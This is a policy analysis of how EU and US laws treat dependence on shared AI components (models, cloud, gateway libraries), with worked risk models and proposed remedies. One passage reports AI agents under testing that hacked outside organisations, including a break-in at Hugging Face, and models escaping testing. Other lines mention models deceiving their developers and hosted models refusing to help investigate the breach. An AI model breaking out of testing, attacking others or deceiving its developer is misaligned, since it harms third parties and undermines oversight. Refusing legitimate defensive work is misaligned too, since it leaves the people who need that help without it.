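The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Training the frontier model took fifteen times the threshold, and training the hospital model took about one-fourteenth of it.

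The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must consider seven criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Five concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and abilities, and two concern its reach, measured by registered business users and end-users. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

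*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four extra duties for developers in this tier. They must test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Open-weight developers are not exempt from these duties.

None of the four duties requires the developer to keep its service running. Most outages would not count as serious incidents. The Act's definition covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is serious and irreversible. A three-hour outage would therefore qualify only if it led to another listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health.

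### Capability and reach, but not replaceability

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act's criteria do not include substitutability, which is a main criterion for financial authorities.

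This difference will matter more as powerful models multiply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A hospital that could choose among 200 such models would depend less on any one of them, yet all 200 would be in the upper tier unless their developers won exceptions. The Commission must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

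Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that the threshold may also miss small models embedded in critical infrastructure, while including large models that society hardly relies on. They doubt that the power to designate models could bring in those far below the frontier. Under the Act, systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

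The Act can arguably be read more broadly. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) cites a passage in the Act's introduction under which a model can present systemic risk through high-impact capabilities or through a significant impact on the market due to its reach, and concludes that counting reach is legally feasible. However, an introduction carries less legal weight than a definition, so a developer designated for reach alone could reasonably challenge the designation in court.

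Even the broader reading would probably not help with the hospital model. Röttger and colleagues propose that whoever offers a model to users, including privately to their own staff, should report the number of monthly users, and that officials should add up the figures for each model. Small operators would be exempt. If 1,000 hospitals each had 300 staff using the prescription model, it would have 300,000 users, but the official total could be zero because each hospital might be too small to report. The proposal also would not count patients, because they do not use the model directly. Röttger and colleagues expect the threshold for systemic risk to be in the millions of users, and explicitly leave aside models in critical settings such as health care.

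The Act also does little about models from different suppliers making the same mistake, because it regulates each model separately. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the Act. It lists four risks that every signatory in the upper tier must assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hacker and colleagues criticise the list for omitting large-scale discrimination and false information. Developers may still identify such risks under a more general part of the code.

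### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the frontier developer, 3% would be $600 million. Under a regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the Commission may appoint independent experts for such tests and request a model's source code. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

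The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions on 24 August. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that developers in the upper tier received additional questions about their extra duties. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A supervisor could learn something about dependence from these reports, but they come only from customers with a complaint.

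The Act is harder to apply to a case that arose in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, so this exclusion could leave one of the most serious incidents at a shared component outside the rules. But developers in the upper tier must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to ignore risks that arise before release.

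The Act also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it did this to a widely used rented model, every European customer would lose access at the same time. An order against an open-weight model would not remove the copies hospitals already have.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later adaptation, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

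New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of how much others depend on a company's model. In California, a start-up with revenue of $400 million would not have to publish a safety framework even if every hospital in the state relied on its model, while a large company that trained an equally powerful model mainly for its own staff would have to publish one.

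California's definition of a critical safety incident also has little to do with reliability. It covers, for example, the theft of a model or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not an outage of any length. The Illinois audits may make developers' safety promises more credible, but if those promises concern only catastrophic misuse and loss of control, an auditor has no reason to check whether there is a backup data centre.

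### The voluntary federal accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

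The accord applies to companies that agree to it, so it needs no threshold. The six companies cover more of the AI stack than the state laws do, because Nvidia designs chips and both Google and SpaceX provide computing to other companies. But Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, are not among them. The new standards could include recovery from outages, but missing a voluntary target would not break the law.

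### Security rules for open-source software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to commercially supplied software and devices, whether or not they use AI. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties start in December 2027.

Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it have no duties under this law. The law sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software that it helps to develop, but authorities cannot fine it. The five volunteers who maintain the gateway are not a steward, because no organisation supports their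 work.

Most of the work therefore falls on companies that sell products containing the library. They must check the components they use, tell the maintainers about any flaws they find, and keep a list of at least the product's direct components. A hospital that builds its own assistant from the library and doesn't sell it has none of these duties.

The component lists could help regulators find chokepoints. The law allows national authorities to request them for a whole category of products to assess how much the EU depends on particular software, especially free software. No other law discussed here comes as close to counting the products that rely on a shared component. But authorities don't have to request the lists, and a list of direct components could miss a library that arrives inside another package, as LiteLLM often did.

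### Rules on switching cloud supplier

Other laws are meant to make suppliers easier to replace. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud supplier can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The supplier must normally complete the move within another 30 days, but can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must take due care to keep the service running during the move, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

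These rules reduce the time and cost of a planned move. They are much less useful in a sudden failure, and they don't address the retesting needed when changing models.

Competition authorities could go further. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That Act's criteria include customer lock-in and switching costs, so it comes closer than the AI Act to testing whether a provider can be replaced. But its duties mainly protect competition and would not require a cloud company to have better generators. A British competition inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the authorities consider investigating the same two companies.

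### How the tests rank the three suppliers

We again measure dependence by multiplying each component's share by its replacement time. If each component disappeared for good, the average loss per hospital would be 0.5 × 20 = 10 days for the frontier model, 0.3 × 120 = 36 days for the hospital model and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 days for the gateway.

| Test | Frontier developer | Hospital model | Gateway library |
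|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10²⁵ operations | Included | Too small | Not a model |
| EU AI Act: 10,000 registered business users | Included | Hospitals download it without registering | Not a model |
| US states: over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Included | Too small | Not a model |
| White House accord | Included if it signs | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| Cyber Resilience Act: commercial software | Apps that customers install | Probably outside, because it is free | Outside, but sellers of products containing it must check it |
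| Dependence: average days lost per hospital | 10 | 36 | 0.8 |

The hospital model ranks first on the dependence test, although the AI laws give priority to the frontier developer. These figures probably understate the gap, because losing prescription checks for a day is worse than losing help with letters. The AI laws should still cover the frontier developer, since its model could help attackers in ways that the hospital model could not.

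The dependence test also has a weakness. It ranks the gateway last, which is fair for an outage but not for tampering. Removing a tampered library does not undo the theft of passwords, as LiteLLM's users found. To judge the risk of tampering, a regulator would also need to know how many hospitals install new versions automatically.

### Components that no rule reaches

The AI laws place no separate duties on the publisher of a training dataset. European rules require a model's developer to summarise its training data. These summaries may reveal that many models share a source, but nobody has to repair the source. The rules cover tokenizers only as part of a model. General European rules require model hubs to act on reports of illegal content, but none specifically requires them to check popular model files for tampering. None of these laws has special rules for AI protocols or registries.

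The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as some medical devices, will close part of the gap. They have been postponed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Makers of high-risk systems will then need written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access the makers require. But the law exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools that are not general-purpose models, so this requirement doesn't cover the gateway library either.

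Duties to keep a service running apply mainly to parts of the AI stack other than models. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies and data centres to plan for backups and recovery, and the rules for critical suppliers to banks are similar. Makers of high-risk AI systems will have to make them robust, and may use backups to do so. No AI law requires a model developer to restore service within a set time, keep an older version available or give customers notice before retiring a model.

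The laws also require little information about dependence. The AI Act uses a count of registered users, which shows how many customers a developer has but not what they use the model for or how quickly they could stop using it. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a supplier to report how many deployments rely on it. For the prescription model, the institute couldn't supply that number because hospitals can copy the model without telling the institute, so a health regulator would have to ask the hospitals.

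## How should a regulator choose between diversifying a component and supervising it?

A regulator should encourage more suppliers where suppliers mostly fail separately and users can switch between them in practice, and supervise the component where suppliers tend to fail together or users cannot leave. It will often need to do some of both, and it will have to choose without good figures for either.

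A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. In the model, a hundred firms use a component, and each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. Harm equals the square of the number of firms hit at once, to account for the extra harm when firms are hit together. A failure that hits a hundred firms therefore does a hundred times as much harm as one that hits ten.

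If one supplier serves all the firms, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100² = 200 a year.

If five independent suppliers serve 20 firms each and K suppliers fail, the harm is (20K)², or 400K². The average of K² is the variance of K plus the square of its mean, or 5 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.1² = 0.108. The expected harm is therefore 400 × 0.108, or about 43.

Now suppose that 30% of each supplier's failures have a common cause (a beta factor of 0.3). The common cause occurs in 0.6% of years and makes all the suppliers fail together, which contributes 0.006 × 100² = 60. Each supplier also has a 1.4% chance of failing independently. By the same calculation as before, these independent failures contribute about 29, for a total of about 89.

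To match five independent suppliers, supervising the single supplier would have to cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.43%, about 4.6-fold. If the five suppliers shared a common cause of failure, supervision would have to cut the rate only to 0.89%, about 2.2-fold.

| Arrangement | Expected harm | Cut in the single supplier's failure rate needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 200 | None |
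| Five suppliers, independent | 43 | 4.6-fold |
| Five suppliers, 30% of failures in common | 89 | 2.2-fold |
| Ten suppliers, 30% in common | 76 | 2.6-fold |
| Five less reliable suppliers (4% each), 30% in common | 182 | 1.1-fold |

### Which assumptions matter most

The choice depends heavily on the share of failures that suppliers have in common. If that share is 30%, the common cause alone does 60 units of harm however many suppliers there are, so diversification can never reduce harm more than a supervisor who cuts the single supplier's failure rate 3.3-fold. A supervisor of five suppliers should look first for causes of failure that they share. The common cause accounts for less than a third of each supplier's failures, but removing it would reduce the expected harm from 89 units to about 30.

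The new suppliers also have to be about as reliable as the old one. If they are small challengers that fail twice as often, most of the benefit disappears, as the last row of the table shows.

The most arbitrary assumption is that harm grows with the square of the number of firms hit. If harm grew in proportion to that number, expected harm would be the same with one supplier or five, and only supervision would reduce it. If harm grew with the cube, supervision would have to cut the failure rate about 20-fold to match five independent suppliers, but only 3-fold to match five suppliers with 30% of their failures in common.

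A regulator doesn't know any of these numbers well, and nobody has shown that supervising technology suppliers even halves failures. The common share also seems to be much higher for wrong answers than for outages, so for the same model, a second supplier may be the right remedy for outages and inspection for errors.

### A second supplier and a tested switch

Firms can keep one main supplier and have a backup ready. If half of the hundred firms can switch at once, a failure hits only 50 firms, and the expected harm falls from 200 to 0.02 × 50² = 50. That is nearly as good as having five independent suppliers. If 30% of the main supplier's failures also disable the backup, the expected harm rises to 0.006 × 100² + 0.014 × 50² = 95.

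Evidence on whether firms can switch is mixed. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had been using it. Within a day their use had almost entirely stopped, and most went back to an older Claude model. The share of their code changes that were merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging, but the programmers had had Fable 5 for only three days and mostly approved their own changes. They also moved to another model from the same company, which is easier than changing suppliers, as a bank might have to do in the middle of a working day.

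In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced models their developers had permanently shut down, and estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, typically more than a month after. Not all of the affected applications were broken in the meantime, since some were no longer in use. Software that already sent its requests through a gateway or similar layer was about as late as the rest, so a supervisor should not accept a gateway as proof that a firm is ready to switch. Only about 8% of projects moved to a different supplier.

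Switching to a backup supplier can work well when somebody has built and tested the switch. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated failures mid-conversation, forcing 750 changes of supplier. When their software sent the backup model the whole conversation, the model retained the earlier facts in 99.2% of cases. When it sent only the customer's latest message, the model retained almost nothing. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells a gateway, and their comparison is rather generous to it. By their own description, the free gateway LiteLLM passes on the identical request, which in the usual format already contains the whole conversation.

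Their more useful finding is that, with a hundred conversations running at once, software that kept retrying at fixed intervals flooded the backup with requests until the backup locked everyone out. Waiting longer after each attempt and randomly varying the wait fixed the problem, which a test with a single conversation would have missed. In a companion paper, *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe faults in which a gateway reports success but loses part of a conversation or garbles an instruction to a tool, so a switching test has to check the content of the answers as well as whether they arrive.

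Staff or simple rules can serve as a backup instead of another model. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls a dependency "degradable" if a firm can switch to such a fallback within the time it can tolerate, and "irreducible" if it can't. A bank's customer assistant is degradable as long as the bank keeps enough people in its call centre. A system that screens payments for fraud becomes irreducible once the bank has discarded the rules-based program that the system replaced. Shelby advises counting a fallback only if it has staff, skills and regular practice.

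### An open-weight model as the backup

A supplier or government can cut off a firm's access to a second rented model, but neither can withdraw an open-weight backup that the firm already has. Such a backup let Hugging Face continue investigating its July break-in after hosted models had refused to help.

It also makes the firm responsible for keeping the model running. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures that users of open-source models reported, and traced most of them to installation, settings and the surrounding software. A bank that downloads a model and leaves it on a disk may be unable to get it working in an emergency.

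Renting the same open-weight model from a hosting company avoids some of that work, but hosts differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that slow responses made up less than 0.3% of calls on some hosts and nearly 5% on others. Some hosts also labelled failed requests as successful, which could prevent a gateway from switching when it should. A firm therefore needs to test the model on the host it intends to use. It also needs to test the model on its own work, because people adapt to a particular model over time, and a replacement with similar abilities may not be as useful to them straight away (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026).

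### Staged updates and longer notice

Releasing an update to a few customers first limits the damage without any extra supplier. Suppose half of the single supplier's failures come from faulty updates, and ten of the hundred firms get each update before the others. If the trial catches 80% of the faulty updates, the expected harm falls from 200 to about 121:

- Failures that have nothing to do with updates: 0.01 × 100² = 100
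- Faulty updates caught in the trial: 0.008 × 10² = 0.8
- Faulty updates missed in the trial: 0.002 × 100² = 20

Nearly all the remaining harm from updates comes from faults the trial misses, so a regulator could also ask suppliers to check each new version on a fixed set of cases before wider release.

Retiring a model calls for notice instead. Kim estimates that 89% of projects leaving Anthropic's retired models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, moved after the shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI product retired with a year's notice. But the one-year figure comes from a single product, and customers had to rewrite their software to replace it, which may have made them plan earlier. Six months' notice for another OpenAI model hardly helped. Still, a minimum notice period would cost suppliers little, since so few customers leave.

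### Stress tests across the whole sector

A hundred banks may each pass their own switching test and still fail together. Suppose they all name the same rival as a backup, and it has room for only 30 of them. When the main supplier fails, 70 banks have no model, and the expected harm is 0.02 × 70² = 98, though it would have appeared to be zero from their separate tests.

Only a joint exercise would reveal the shortage. Supervisors could choose a day, ask the largest users of a model to switch their important work away from it, and record how many succeeded and how long they took. Raconteur, a business publication, also urges banks to test what happens when a key model becomes unavailable. It reports that members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a discussion group with the industry, found few alternatives for models and computing. A live exercise could cause the disruption it is meant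 to prevent, so a first attempt might use copies of old requests and reserve the rival's capacity.

### Common incident reports

Reports alone do not prevent failures, but a regulator needs them to estimate the share of failures in common. Each report should give the component and version, the cause, the start and end times, and whether a backup worked. It should also name the supplier's own suppliers where the firm knows them. Grouping reports by use, such as credit scoring or fraud detection, would hide some of the failures that different uses share. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises European Central Bank research which found that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

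Regulators can already begin to study the effects of outages using public records. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compares 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers, collected from status pages and other reports, with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when a trader installs a new trading program. On a day with an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual installed a new program, but programs already running kept trading as normal. An outage therefore does much less immediate harm to a firm that uses AI to write its software than to one that needs a model's answer for every transaction, and incident forms should include a question about which of these applies.

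Status pages cannot show which customers an outage affected, and providers decide what to post on them. Compulsory reports would provide the missing information, though firms would need to trust the regulator to keep their details confidential.

### Money for maintainers

Free software often has no supplier for a regulator to supervise. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression library included in most Linux systems. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the library's overworked volunteer maintainer.

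A second paid reviewer would make such an attack harder. Funding could also support a safer release process at projects like LiteLLM. As with better backup power at a cloud company, no single user has much reason to pay for these measures, but a government or an industry levy could fund them. Germany already pays for the upkeep of important open-source software through its Sovereign Tech Agency.

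Funding works best when it pays for specific tasks, such as reviewing code or isolating the release system. Some volunteers will not want the obligations that come with funding, and the money does not help firms that never install the repaired version.

### Who keeps a model running after a bankruptcy

A supplier can also fail by running out of money, which a firm's technical backups may not protect against. Character.AI, a consumer chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, an American procedure that usually lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Seven weeks later, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer that had bid over $32 million for the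 service and its models, subject to court approval.

A firm that depends on a bankrupt company's model can't count on a buyer taking over in time, because a quick sale may not be a proper one. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models, because the company might have had no right to some of the data. A bank that depended on such a model would want a quick sale, but the people whose conversations helped train it might want the sale stopped.

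Somebody also has to pay for electricity, servers and staff while customers move to other providers. In *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review), Claudia Koon Ghee Wee calls any shortfall in this funding the "continuity-funding gap" and describes two ways of filling it. When UKCloud, which served British public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022, the government provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs. By February 2023 its customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. When the American data centre operator Cyxtera entered Chapter 11 in 2023, its lenders committed up to $200 million, and the company reported no interruption.

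AI suppliers may be harder to keep running because so many parties are involved. Wee cites a company that borrowed $27.3 billion to build a data centre campus in Louisiana for Meta to lease. The published terms cover repaying investors if the leases end, but do not establish whether any service running there could continue. A hospital using such a service would have no contract with the lenders whose decisions might matter most.

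Several arrangements would help:

- **Escrow.** A supplier deposits its model files, code and instructions with a third party, which releases them if the supplier becomes insolvent. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, written by an escrow company, adds the settings and step-by-step guides that staff would need. The files are of little use without suitable chips and people who know how to run them.
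- **Step-in rights.** A cloud company or another operator agrees in advance to run the model for a fixed period. It needs the licence and the files beforehand, and somebody has to pay it.
- **A reserve.** The supplier sets aside money that its ordinary creditors cannot reach. UKCloud's customers took about four months to leave, so four months of running costs would be a reasonable first guess.
- **Exit rights.** Morgan Lewis' *building exit rights and portability into ai deals* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that customers secure rights to their prompts and test data and an express duty on the supplier to help a replacement. These rights are cheap to agree at the start, but an insolvent supplier may have nobody left to carry out that duty.

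For a rented model that many hospitals or banks rely on, I would combine a reserve with step-in rights. Either is much weaker alone, because nobody can use the money to run the model without its files, and an operator who has the files will not work for long without pay.

### What designation costs

Designation is the strongest form of supervision discussed so far, and it may soon apply to AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected specialist developers to come under the EU's direct oversight of technology suppliers to the financial sector.

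Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A duty that costs £5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue from a supplier with £50 billion in sales, but 10% from one with £50 million. If such costs drove four of the model's five suppliers out of business, the expected harm would rise from 89 to 200. To offset that rise, supervision would have to make the remaining supplier at least 2.2 times as reliable. Britain largely avoids this problem by placing the duties only on designated suppliers. But banks may prefer those suppliers because they seem safer, which would still strengthen the incumbents. In Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026), the trade association techUK argues for more choice of AI and cloud suppliers and more flexible purchasing.

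Designating a company may also suggest that the government will rescue it, which encourages carelessness, as with clearing houses. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges governments to prepare now to resist AI companies' demands for rescue. UKCloud is a useful precedent because public money kept the service running while customers left, but the company still closed. A government could promise to do the same for AI suppliers, which would protect users but not shareholders.

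I would worry most about false assurance. Suppose half of the hundred firms have a working backup, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 50² = 50. The government then designates the supplier, and supervision halves its failure rate to 1%. If the firms relax and only 20 keep a working backup, the expected harm rises to 0.01 × 80² = 64, even though the supplier is more reliable.

### A main remedy for each component

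A regulator may be unable to carry out even a well-chosen remedy. Sim and colleagues suggest weighing how exposed a country is to a component, how important the component is, and whether the government can realistically change anything. They conclude that Britain should accept its dependence on the large cloud companies and manage it, citing UKCloud's collapse as a warning against trying to build a national rival. They favour more active measures for Singapore's dependence on AI models, which are easier to replace.

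The table applies the same reasoning to the shared components of the AI stack. Most need more than one remedy, and a component may need a stricter one if it starts to support payments or medical decisions.

| Component | Main remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Spare computing capacity | New manufacturers take years to build up, while installed chips keep working |
| Cloud computing | Designation and direct supervision | Few customers can leave, and a handful of companies serve most of them |
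| Rented base model | A second supplier, with switching tests across the sector | Outages at different developers seldom coincide, but rivals may lack room for everyone |
| Open-weight base model | Public testing, with warnings to users | Anyone can inspect a copy, but nobody can recall or repair all of them |
| Tokenizer | Testing together with its model | A user cannot replace it separately |
| Training dataset | Inspection before training | Removing a defect afterwards usually means retraining the model |
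| Model hub | Saved copies of important files, checked for tampering | A copy is cheap and works during an outage |
| Gateway or orchestration framework | Funding for maintainers, with delayed updates for users | There is often no company to designate, and tampering does more harm than an outage |
| Protocol | Funding for security reviews of the common standard | Splitting the standard would stop tools from working together |
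| Protocol registry | Common reports of malicious tools | Several directories can protect users only if all of them learn what to remove |
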